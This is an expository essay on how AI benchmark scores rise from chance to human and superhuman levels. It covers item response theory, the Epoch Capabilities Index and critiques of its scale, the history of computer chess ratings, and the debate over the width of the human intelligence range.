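# How AI performance rises from chance level to human and superhuman level

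## What a capability curve shows and how the scale affects its shape

A capability curve is a graph of how well artificial intelligence (AI) performs a task, with time, training or size on the horizontal axis. Researchers have drawn such curves for chess programs, for software that identifies objects in photographs, and for language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. The scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that anyone can give to a new system. Forecasters extend the curves to estimate when AI will match people at a task and how soon afterwards it will surpass them.

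People disagree about the shape of capability curves. If performance rises slowly from random guessing for a long time and then passes quickly through the whole range of human skill, people who watch the scores may see little progress until shortly before AI overtakes them. If it rises steadily, the early part of the curve gives fair warning of the rest. The shape depends partly on how AI develops and partly on how someone chose to draw the graph.

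Chance level is the score that random guessing or random play would get, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. A test's floor and ceiling are the lowest and highest scores it can show, and it cannot measure differences in ability beyond them. On a multiple-choice test, the floor is in practice the chance level. The ceiling can be below 100% because some answer keys contain mistakes. Even when many systems score near the ceiling, they may not have mastered the subject. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that such clustering often means only that the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

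The human range runs from a beginner to the best human. People disagree about how wide it is compared with the distance from chance to perfection, and its position changes from test to test. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option exam in graduate-level science, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) lists scores of 22% for skilled people without the relevant training, 81% for experts in the field and 95% for the best model. The bottom of the human range on this exam is at chance level, so a model enters the range as soon as it scores above chance. On ARC-AGI, a test made up of picture puzzles, most people score close to full marks, so a model can improve for years before it reaches their level.

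### Three horizontal axes

A frontier curve shows the best performance of any system against calendar time. A training curve follows one system as it trains. A scaling curve compares similar systems of different sizes, or trained with different amounts of computation. People often confuse these curves when they argue about AI progress. A small network may perform at chance level for most of its training and then learn its task in a few minutes, but we can infer little from that jump about progress over calendar time, because companies release only the finished system. A frontier curve can also jump because a company trained a system with ten times as much computation as anyone before it, even when the scaling curve has no jump.

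But if developers multiply their training computation by about the same factor each year, a capability curve that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of computation will also be straight when plotted against date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that a combined measure of language-model ability rose roughly in a straight line on both plots. They also estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year, with a range across model families from no reduction to fiftyfold. Over a year, therefore, the best models move along the scaling curve as computation grows, and better methods shift the curve itself.

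Even the spacing of the horizontal axis can create or remove a slow start. *EdgeBench* (2026) studies AI agents, systems that act over many steps, as they work at a single task for a long time and learn from their results. It fits the share of the available score that an agent has secured, y, with the rule dy/dτ = βy(1 − y), where τ is the logarithm of elapsed time. In the paper's explanation, what the agent has already worked out helps it find more (the factor y), while the remainder limits what it can still gain (the factor 1 − y). Plotted against the logarithm of time, y follows an S-curve. If β = 1 and the agent has 10% after one hour, it has 50% after nine hours and 90% after 81. Plotted against ordinary time, the same scores follow y = t/(t + 9), with t in hours. This curve is steepest at the start and flattens continuously, so the S shape disappears although the agent's performance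 is the same.

### Basic shapes

Most mathematical accounts of learning start from the gap between current performance and a limit. If each hour of practice removes the same fraction of the gap, the gap shrinks exponentially, for example from 100 to 50 to 25 to 12.5 in equal intervals. In a power law, the gap is proportional to t^(−k), where t is total practice time, so each hour removes a smaller fraction than the last. With k = 0.5, total practice must quadruple to halve the gap. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) derives both patterns from one equation, in which skill S approaches a limit T at a rate proportional to T − S. This gives the exponential. If the rate also depends on the passage of time, for instance by falling off as 1/t, the result is a power law.

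Both forms are steepest at the beginning, so a claim that progress is "slow, then fast" requires either a different curve or a reason why the measure doesn't show the early gains.

The shape of a curve also does not identify its cause. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes three mechanisms that all yield power laws of indistinguishable shape: learners who differ from one another, a task whose parts take very different times to learn, and a long tail of rare situations that the learner meets one by one. A mixture of exponentials with suitably spread rates adds up to a power law. In *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), Viering and Loog reviewed how performance changes with the number of training examples. They found many power laws and exponentials, but also cases where more data made the learner worse, and concluded that no universal form exists.

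A logistic curve starts slowly, with almost exponential growth. It is steepest halfway up and flattens towards its ceiling. A step is the extreme case, where the score is zero below some threshold and at its maximum above it.

The early part of a logistic curve is a poor guide to where progress will stop. The curve can be written as L/(1 + e^(−a(t − m))), with ceiling L and midpoint m. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly L·e^(−am)·e^(at). The early data fix only the growth rate a and the product L·e^(−am), so a curve that levels off soon at a low ceiling fits as well as one that levels off later at a high ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes official forecasters who predicted year after year that growth in solar power would level off, while it continued at the old rate. Later data can also give a wrong ceiling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026)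 fitted curves to record benchmark scores between 2020 and 2025 and got ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 92% for GPQA Diamond. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best fit was a related S-curve with a ceiling of 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

### A steady climb on a test with a floor

Examiners have a standard way to connect ability with test scores, item response theory, and a simple version of it shows how much of a curve's shape can come from the test. Give each system a latent ability θ, a single number inferred from its scores. Give the test a difficulty b, a slope a and a chance level c. The expected score is

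score = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When a system's ability is far below the test's difficulty, σ is near zero and the system scores close to the chance level, c. When ability equals difficulty, σ is one half and the score is midway between chance and 100%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from chance toward 100% as ability increases.

The test has four options, so c = 25%. Ability starts four units below b and rises at a constant rate of one unit a year. The column for a = 1 is the main example, and the other two show the same systems on a test with a shallower slope and on one with a steeper slope.

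| Year | θ − b | Score if a = 0.5 | Score if a = 1 | Score if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 34% | 26% | 25% |
| 1 | −3 | 39% | 29% | 25% |
| 2 | −2 | 45% | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | −1 | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 1 | 72% | 80% | 96% |
| 6 | 2 | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| 7 | 3 | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 91% | 99% | 100% |

With a = 1, the yearly gain goes from about 2 points to 17 and back to 2. A newspaper could report stagnation in year one, a breakthrough in year four and a plateau in year eight. The report of stagnation would be especially hard to avoid, because luck alone moves a guesser's score on a 100-question test by about four points either way, which is more than the first year's gain. With a = 3, scores stay at chance for two years, then rise from 29% to 96% in the two years after year three. With a = 0.5, hardly anyone would call the rise a jump.

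The slope depends largely on how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the curve is steep, because the test separates systems finely around that level and is useless elsewhere. If the difficulties are spread out, the test covers a wider range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisier. If a test's author happens to choose questions of similar difficulty, steady progress will therefore look like a sudden rise.

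If a human beginner has ability b − 1 and the best human has ability b + 1, then in every column AI enters the human range in year three and leaves it in year five. Its score rises by 19, 35 or 67 points in those two years, depending on the slope.

### Elo ratings and log-odds

Games have no answer key, so players get their ratings from one another. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a scale on which a fixed difference means a fixed expected score. If A has rating R_A and B has R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

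E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player with a lead of 100 Elo points has an expected score of 64%, which rises to 76% with a lead of 200 and 91% with a lead of 400, whether the players are novices or masters. The formula is the same as the one for tests, except that the opponent's rating replaces the exam's difficulty and there is no minimum score from guessing. One unit of ability in the table corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

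A program's results can follow an S-shaped curve even when its rating rises in a straight line. A program that starts 400 points below the world champion and gains 100 points a year would score 9% against the champion at first, then 15, 24, 36, 50, 64, 76, 85 and 91% in successive years.

The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success, turn the S-curve back into a straight line. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2. In the four-option example, p must first be corrected for guessing, using p = (score − c)/(1 − c). The log-odds then equal a(θ − b), which rises evenly. The method fails near chance level because no test of ordinary length can distinguish a score of 25.5% from one of 26.5%, yet these scores imply abilities more than one unit apart, which in the example is more than a year of progress.

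### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, so tracking progress over a long period requires putting many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known attempt, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks.

A single test distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, at 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and at 1% on a mock version of a competition exam for strong secondary-school students. GSM8K is more useful for comparing earlier models, such as two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 that scored 17% and 70%. The competition exam separates later ones, with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 9% and GPT-5 scoring 91% in August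 2025. Scores from models evaluated on several tests link those tests to one another.

The index links benchmarks with the logistic formula, without the guessing term, so a model's expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Ho and colleagues, who introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them. Many sets of values fit equally well, because the predicted scores stay the same if one adds a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by a constant and divides the slopes by it. The scale's zero and unit are therefore conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and gives a range of plausible values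 for every other model.

Benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with capability. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a machine-learning test, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so the same progress looks much more abrupt on ARC-AGI. The precision of the index also depends on where a score falls. In a toy calculation, *A benchmark is a sensor* places a model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, at 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a model that scores 95% at 176, give or take 4.

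The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so any straight-line rise in the index over time is not simply built into the method. Epoch AI goes further and describes the scale itself as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

### Lewis's argument about the vertical axis

In *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis denies that this or any other scale of AI capability has trustworthy intervals. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, one more degree is the same increase anywhere on the scale. A claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down needs an interval scale, not just a ranking, because it compares the sizes of gains. A textbook by the Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point with two models of ability 1.8 and 0.9. Calling the first twice as able is meaningful only if that ratio corresponds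 to a relation between the models themselves.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the three main AI companies each have safety thresholds that refer to an acceleration of AI progress, and it proposes measuring the normal pace with a trend line through the Epoch index. If the intervals on that index are set by convention, then a finding that a company has crossed its threshold also depends on that convention.

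Lewis separates two steps, one from a score to the thing the test measures and another from that thing to what people care about. If one pupil scores six out of ten on a mathematics test and another scores four, that is decent evidence that the first is better at mathematics, but not that they are 50% better. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on which Lewis builds, gives an AI example. FrontierMath had 300 problems in its main set, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one trick that works on all 60.

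A statistical index was supposed to fix this, but Lewis's main objection is that its intervals come from the logistic formula and not from the data. On a logistic scale, the step from 80% to 90% on a test is twice as large as the step from 50% to 60%. If scores instead rise in a straight line from 0 to 100%, the two steps are equal. When Ho and colleagues tried both, the logistic version accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Lewis adds that the index also assumes that the curves for all benchmarks have the same form and differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the index could only rank the models.

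One could instead tighten the assumptions by using only tests with equal slopes. The scale would then have genuine intervals, like Elo's. But these would be intervals in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and inferring real-world ability in mathematics or programming from them would be as uncertain as before.

The supply of tests may also affect the curve's shape. People write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many of the newer ones test mathematics, programming and long reasoning. At about the same time, developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lewis suspects that the index tilted towards what these models did best, which would explain some of its faster rise since 2024,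 but grants that the same figures also fit a real acceleration.

### Which claims about shape survive

Suppose Lewis is right and the true scale of ability is an unknown stretching of the index that preserves only the order of the systems. A program that was weaker than the best human in one year and stronger in the next would still be so however the scale was stretched. The dates when AI passes each human level therefore stay the same, and so does the time between them, because calendar time has equal intervals. We can say that AI took forty years to reach the level of a beginner and five more to pass the champion without knowing how far apart in ability the beginner and the champion are.

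We cannot conclude that AI improved faster in those five years than in the forty before, because the human range may be narrow and AI may have gone through it at its usual pace. Three systems that score 1, 2 and 3 on one scale may score 10, 100 and 1,000 on another that ranks them in the same order, so progress is steady on the first scale and explosive on the second. Claims about the size of a gap fail for the same reason. Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many users had the opposite impression. Without agreed intervals, there is no fact about which step was larger.

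Claims that progress is accelerating are shaky even if we accept the index. Ho and colleagues built a method to detect when the pace of progress doubles and ran it on simulated histories in which the pace never changed. It wrongly detected a doubling in 38% of them.

Dating when AI crosses a human level requires a test whose floor and ceiling lie outside the human range. Otherwise, systems of different ability will get the same score. It also requires a single scale of ability that fits both people and machines, and often none does. Most people do well on ARC-AGI and badly on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore replaces the single ability with four. It estimates that, as of late August 2026, the best models had probably passed every human group on scientific knowledge but were between average people and experts on abstract puzzles.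 The date when AI passed through the human range is therefore different for each kind of task.

### The case for using the scales anyway

The best reply to Lewis is that we can judge a scale by how useful it is for prediction, even if there is no one true scale. A forecaster who extends a straight line on the index can convert the result back into expected scores on particular tests, and anyone can check those scores when the next models appear. Most stretched versions of the index would forecast badly. Ho and colleagues also found a roughly straight-line relation between their estimates and the logarithm of each model's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time). One accounted for 85% of the variation in the other, and two arbitrary scales need not be related in this way.

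In the discussion under *General capability*, a commenter pointed to how closely the various measures agree. Lewis accepted this as partial evidence that some models are more capable in general, but held that it does not let us convert a difference in score into a difference in performance at anything else. Measures can also agree because they share a distortion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on several measures and notes that those showing it are mostly about programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training.

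The reply seems strong enough to support short-term forecasts of test scores, but too weak to support a claim that AI as a whole is now improving twice as fast. Lewis concedes part of the reply's argument. Reasonable changes to the assumed curve affect the details of the index more than its overall trend, and data can sometimes show which curve fits better. For example, chess statisticians replaced the normal distribution with the logistic because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal distribution predicted.

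Capability scales are most reliable in games. Being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess, so skill can be inferred from results with little difficulty, and an Elo gap corresponds to a definite expected score. Lewis still doubts that Elo measures everything people mean by skill. The best chess programs no longer lose to humans, more because they make no clear mistakes than because they find brilliant moves. They draw with one another so often that organisers start their matches from deliberately unbalanced positions.

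## Chess: about fifty years from beginner to superhuman

Computer chess has one of the longest performance records of any AI task. Forecasters have used it mostly to test the argument that, because people differ so little in intelligence, an AI as smart as an ordinary person will almost immediately overtake the smartest people.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, gave the argument its usual imagery in his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that we think of intelligence as a line with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other because we deal socially only with other humans. He proposed instead a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end that extends far to the right.

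Yudkowsky argued that the idiot and Einstein have similar brains, since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had a few minor genetic advantages, but Yudkowsky called the distance between the two "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and far smaller than the distance from the idiot to a chimpanzee. He also thought that minds could be much more capable than Einstein's, because evolution did not shape the brain for science. Most people, for example, need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

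The essay doesn't estimate how long AI would take to get from the idiot to Einstein. But in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would at some point leap far ahead of everything else on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014) to illustrate how far machines could exceed people. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the timing with invented dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). In his example, AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, and for all we know it could then match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

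To predict dates from facts about brains, the argument must also assume that a small difference in brain design means little work for the people building AI. This could be false. Two brains can have almost identical layouts, yet engineers can need decades to get AI from the performance of one to that of the other. For chess, we can look up how long this progress took.

### From Bernstein's program to modern engines

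Katja Grace compiled the dates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) for AI Impacts, a project that gathers historical evidence for AI forecasting. On the Elo scale, a beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in May 2014.

In about 1957, Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM wrote the first program to play complete games of chess, but the evidence of how well it played is weak. In a chart for the book *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec rated a 1957 machine, apparently Bernstein's, at around 800, but gave no source. A 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, also without a source. AI Impacts used Moravec's figure, partly because Moravec seemed more reliable and partly because the later starting date makes the human range look narrower, so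 that any error would favour Yudkowsky's side.

Progress over the next forty years was fairly regular. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, entered tournaments against people and earned a rating of roughly 1400. Belle, a purpose-built machine from Bell Labs, reached master level in 1983, with a rating of about 2250. In 1988 Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

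AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association gave the program Rybka 1.2 a rating of 2902. The highest human rating up to then was Kasparov's 2851, and Carlsen's later record is also below Rybka's figure. Many people use the date of the rematch instead, but six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger, and AI Impacts notes that Deep Blue's win does not imply a higher rating than Kasparov's.

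| Player | Elo rating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moving at random | around 0, a rough guess | |
| Human beginner | 800 | |
| Bernstein's program | around 800, on weak evidence | 1957 |
| Average human player | 1500 | |
| Human professional | 2200 | |
| Highest human rating | 2882 | 2014 |
| Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 2006 |
| Best engine on the Swedish list | 3558 | July 2020 |

By this count, machines took 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman. The doubtful entries do not change this figure much. If Bernstein's program was much worse than Moravec thought, some other program still passed 800 before Mac Hack reached 1400 in 1967, so the rise took at least 39 years. If we keep the 1957 start but treat Deep Blue as the end point, it took 40 years.

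Programs do not appear to have slowed down or sped up as they passed the best humans. They gained roughly 2,100 rating points in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 a year, and another 656 in the 14 years to 2020, or 47 a year. Comparisons between program and human ratings are rough, because the Swedish association rates programs mainly from games against other programs, human ratings come from games between people, and few games connect the two groups. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit to chess performance. The 2020 engine's lead over Carlsen's record rating gives it an expected score of 98%. By 2017, a phone could run a program capable of beating Carlsen.

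### Almost no slow start

In chess, the nearest equivalent to the 25% that random guessing scores on a four-option exam is the Elo rating of a player who picks legal moves at random. Nobody has a reliable rating for such a player, but a plausible guess is zero, give or take a couple of hundred points. The zero is a coincidence, since the Elo scale has no natural starting point.

On that guess, a beginner is 800 points above chance level and should score about 99% against the random mover. The best human is another 2,100 points above the beginner. If programs had gained the first 800 points at their later rate of 43 a year, it would have taken almost 19 years. But the first program that could play a whole game was already about as good as a beginner, so the time between playing at all and playing like a beginner was roughly zero. Given the sources, AI Impacts doesn't rely on the exact figure,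 but it concludes that the gap was shorter than decades.

Bernstein's program looked four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and considered seven plausible moves at each step, which gives 7⁴, or 2,401, lines of play. Even with no understanding of strategy, a program that counts the pieces at the end of each line will avoid many of the blunders beginners make, such as leaving a queen where the opponent can take it for nothing. The rules of chess are short enough to write directly into a program, and looking a little way ahead is much better than choosing moves at random.

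Engineers had computers for about a decade before they had a complete chess program in 1957. That decade could be called a slow start, but it was much shorter than the time programs took to cross the human range. It also would not have appeared as a plateau on a graph, because there was no performance to plot.

An observer could still have seen a long plateau, because a steadily rising rating produces an S-curve of results against a fixed opponent. Suppose programs had started at a rating of 800 in 1957 and gained exactly 43 points a year, and someone had tested each year's best program only against a champion with Kasparov's rating of 2851. The program's expected score would have stayed below 9% for about 38 years, then risen from 9% to 91% over the next 19.

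### Why the rating rose in a nearly straight line

Coles's chart shows chess programs rising from a rating of 1300 to 2800 over roughly forty years, at a fairly even pace. The chart seems to date from before 1993, so its final years were a projection, which turned out about right.

In a comment on Slate Star Codex in 2017, a reader called cnq7 offered an explanation for this steadiness. Early programs worked mainly by examining possible sequences of moves and replies to some depth. If a program considers b moves at every turn and looks d half-moves ahead, it must examine about b^d positions. The depth it can reach with N positions is therefore

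d = ln N / ln b.

Each extra half-move multiplies the work by b, so the computation a program needs grows exponentially with the depth of its search. Over the same decades, computers became exponentially faster. When N doubles at regular intervals, ln N rises linearly, and so does d. If each extra half-move adds about the same number of Elo points, the rating also rises linearly.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Alpha–beta pruning lets a program abandon a line as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than one it has already examined. At best, this cuts b, the effective number of moves per position, to about the square root of 35, or six. Doubling the computer's speed then adds ln 2/ln 6, or about 0.4, half-moves of depth.

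*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware. If hardware doubled every two years, it doubled about 24 times in the 49 years to 2006, which would be worth between 700 and 1,500 points. Programs actually gained about 2,100. Faster computers may therefore account for a third to two-thirds of the climb, and the rest would have to come from better software and larger or more specialised machines. This is a rough calculation, and a doubling may have been worth more to early programs than to later ones.

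The straight line depends on how much computation was available as well as on the game. If computers had stopped getting faster in 1975, the same programs would have improved much more slowly. Another commenter, Kurt Dietrich, gave this as a reason not to extrapolate from chess. He pointed out that engineers working on self-driving cars could not rely on faster hardware in the same way.

A strong human player examines far fewer positions than a chess program and relies on experience to dismiss most moves without thinking about them. Alexander replied to cnq7 that this made the record more puzzling, and asked why examining millions of moves and having good intuitions should "so often work about equally well". A reader called alexsloat suggested that we only hold contests between people and computers where both have a chance. Nobody organises a match in compiling spreadsheets, which people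 would lose, or in political charm, which computers would have lost. If that is right, the long contests we remember partly reflect what people found interesting to compare.

### Grace's argument from the chess record

Grace asked, in Yudkowsky's terms, how long AI would take to go from a normal human level to Einstein's. In chess, AI spent about four decades beating increasingly good players, and in backgammon about two. Checkers resembled chess. A 1952 program could challenge a respectable amateur, and in 1994 Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever, though AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports finding no information about progress in between. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took only two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions to beating the best in 2011. The page's guess is that the whole range from beginner to champion would have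 taken at least a decade.

Grace knew of cases where AI took years instead of decades, but the clearest were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. The argument for extending the slow pattern to general AI is that a general worker has many skills. If AI passes through the human range slowly on each skill, and at different times for different skills, its average performance should also rise slowly. There is also no obvious reason for a more general method to improve faster than a narrow one.

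The argument gives some reason to doubt that AI will cross the human range in days. AI would have to cross the human range in many skills at almost the same time, when several past crossings took decades each. But most of the well-documented cases are board games, and Grace granted that these might be similar enough to one another that all of them are exceptions.

She also gave reasons why general AI might progress differently. Chess programs may have improved mostly through better hardware, while general AI might improve through better algorithms or more training data, which need not arrive at a regular pace. The methods people use to think may also benefit much more from extra hardware than chess programs do.

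To quantify this last possibility, Grace estimated how much a person's chess would improve if their brain doubled in size. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10% of the average and a correlation of about one third with intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, doubling it is an increase of ln 2/ln 1.1, or about seven, standard deviations, which would go with a rise of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence (7 × ⅓). One standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 Elo points. If intelligence accounts for half of a player's advantage, the rise in intelligence would add 2 × 300 × ½ = 300 points, compared with 30 to 60 from doubling a chess program's hardware.

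If each doubling of hardware adds 300 points, closing the 2,100-point gap between a beginner and the best human takes seven doublings, or about 128 times the hardware. If each doubling adds only 30 to 60 points, it takes between 35 and 70 doublings. A developer who could buy a hundred times as much hardware at once would cross almost the whole human range in the first case and only a small part of it in the second.

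The estimate of 300 is fragile, as Grace says. A correlation among people with ordinary brains does not tell us what happens seven standard deviations outside the usual range, and people with larger brains may play better chess for reasons other than brain size. But if general AI gains much more from each doubling of hardware than chess programs did, the same hardware growth will take it through the human range several times faster, and the chess record will be a misleading guide.

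AI Impacts also notes that AI systems might improve themselves. Human programmers improved chess programs without help from the programs' skill at chess. An AI that was good at AI research could speed up its own development, and the pace at which chess programs crossed the human range would then be a weaker guide to its progress.

### How wide is the human range?

Chess ratings count against the first part of Yudkowsky's argument, that people are much alike. About 70% of the rating difference between random play and the best human lies within the human range. The rating for random play is a guess, but an error of a few hundred points would not change this percentage much.

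AI Impacts collects similar evidence from other activities. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre ones take. The running example is a good reply to the anatomical argument, because runners' speeds differ this much even though their bodies all have the same basic design.

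These ratings may not measure the range that Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter under Grace's 2015 post pointed out that strong chess players are both talented and highly trained, and that ratings do not separate the two. The difference between a beginner and Carlsen includes many years of practice, and two people with identical brains could be a thousand points apart if only one of them had studied the game. The commenter would have preferred to know how fast AI crosses the range between people with the same amount of practice, perhaps none. The commenter also raised a selection problem, which is that people may choose competitive games precisely because practice makes such a difference in them.

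This seems to me the most serious weakness in using chess to argue against Yudkowsky. The 49-year figure is unaffected, but it measures how long AI took to get from the level of an unpractised person to that of a practised genius. That could be much longer than the time from an average mind to an exceptional one. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently for this reason.

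### Alexander's candidate explanations

Alexander originally believed Yudkowsky, but found Grace's data convincing enough to ask how both could be right. He began with an explanation from AI Impacts that he attributed to Grace. Every generation of people carries new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people will always differ in ability, however hard or easy it would be to improve on the human brain. Breaking a random part can make a machine worse, but adding a part that improves it may still be hard. Differences between people may therefore be very weak evidence of how hard it is to build a machine cleverer than a given person.

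Alexander thought this left too much unexplained. Mutations may explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. If so, AI should spend most of its history below human level and very little within the human range.

Perhaps chess makes unusually poor use of the brain. Alexander compares a bad player to a child whose expensive gaming computer can only run *Minecraft*, so the child has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The calculator is slow even though the computer is powerful. Similarly, a brain that evolved for moving about in the world might play chess only through clumsy improvisation, while a master has found a way to use much more of its power. The worst human players would then be nearly as bad as possible, which fits the short distance between random play and a beginner. Alexander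 objected that brains did evolve to recognise and avoid objects, as driving requires, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander also considered that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average stays within the human range for a long time. Computers calculate chess moves faster than any person, but for years after Deep Blue's victory, people could exploit positions that programs misjudged, and a person working with a program could beat either alone. He did not doubt that this happens, but he was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often, since that range is supposed to be narrow.

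The remaining explanation is that the human range is wide. Suppose that on some scale of animal intelligence a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans would then be so far above other animals that even the differences among humans are large. An AI that gained points at a constant rate would spend most of its time in the human range, as chess programs did. Alexander thought this explanation fitted the data best, although he found it shocking.

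The only direct support he offered came from brain size, and it depends on the scale used. The encephalization quotient compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2). This is the problem of arbitrary intervals again, and more data on chess cannot settle it. Among humans, brain volume in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Alexander estimated that this range was about as large as the gap between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's.

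If the human range is that wide, steady progress would take a long time to cross it in other fields too, including common sense and scientific planning. But Alexander also saw cause for concern, because evolution would have had to produce an enormous increase in intelligence in a short time. That suggests that, past a certain point, simply adding more of the same ingredients yields much more intelligence. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger once invented. Chess programs had shown nothing like this by 2017, and each improvement had taken a lot of work.

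### Yudkowsky's concession in 2025

In 2025 an X user wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had "underestimated this distance", partly "out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance made up less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He had also won a related bet, apparently about how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

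Some readers of Yudkowsky's reply could not tell what he was conceding. They thought the 2008 essay was about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's, and language models had provided no evidence about that. Yudkowsky then confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He did not retract anything about how far intelligence can go beyond that.

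His concession is smaller than the chess record might suggest. Five years is far longer than weeks or hours, but only about a tenth of the time chess programs needed. And if AI reached the village-idiot level in 2024, it had been crossing the human range for only about a year when he wrote. One participant in the discussion thought it was too soon to call the chart a mistake, because language models had gone from barely reasoning to gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in the eight months after December 2024.

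Others thought the cause was how language models learn. The models train on text that people wrote, so they reach a roughly human level quickly. One participant argued that progress then slows, because anyone can collect ordinary writing from the internet, but it is much harder to collect many examples from exceptional minds. On this view, the crossing is long because the models learn by imitation, and a different kind of AI might still cross the human range quickly. Another participant disputed the slowdown, arguing that performance on the available measures had kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of computation.

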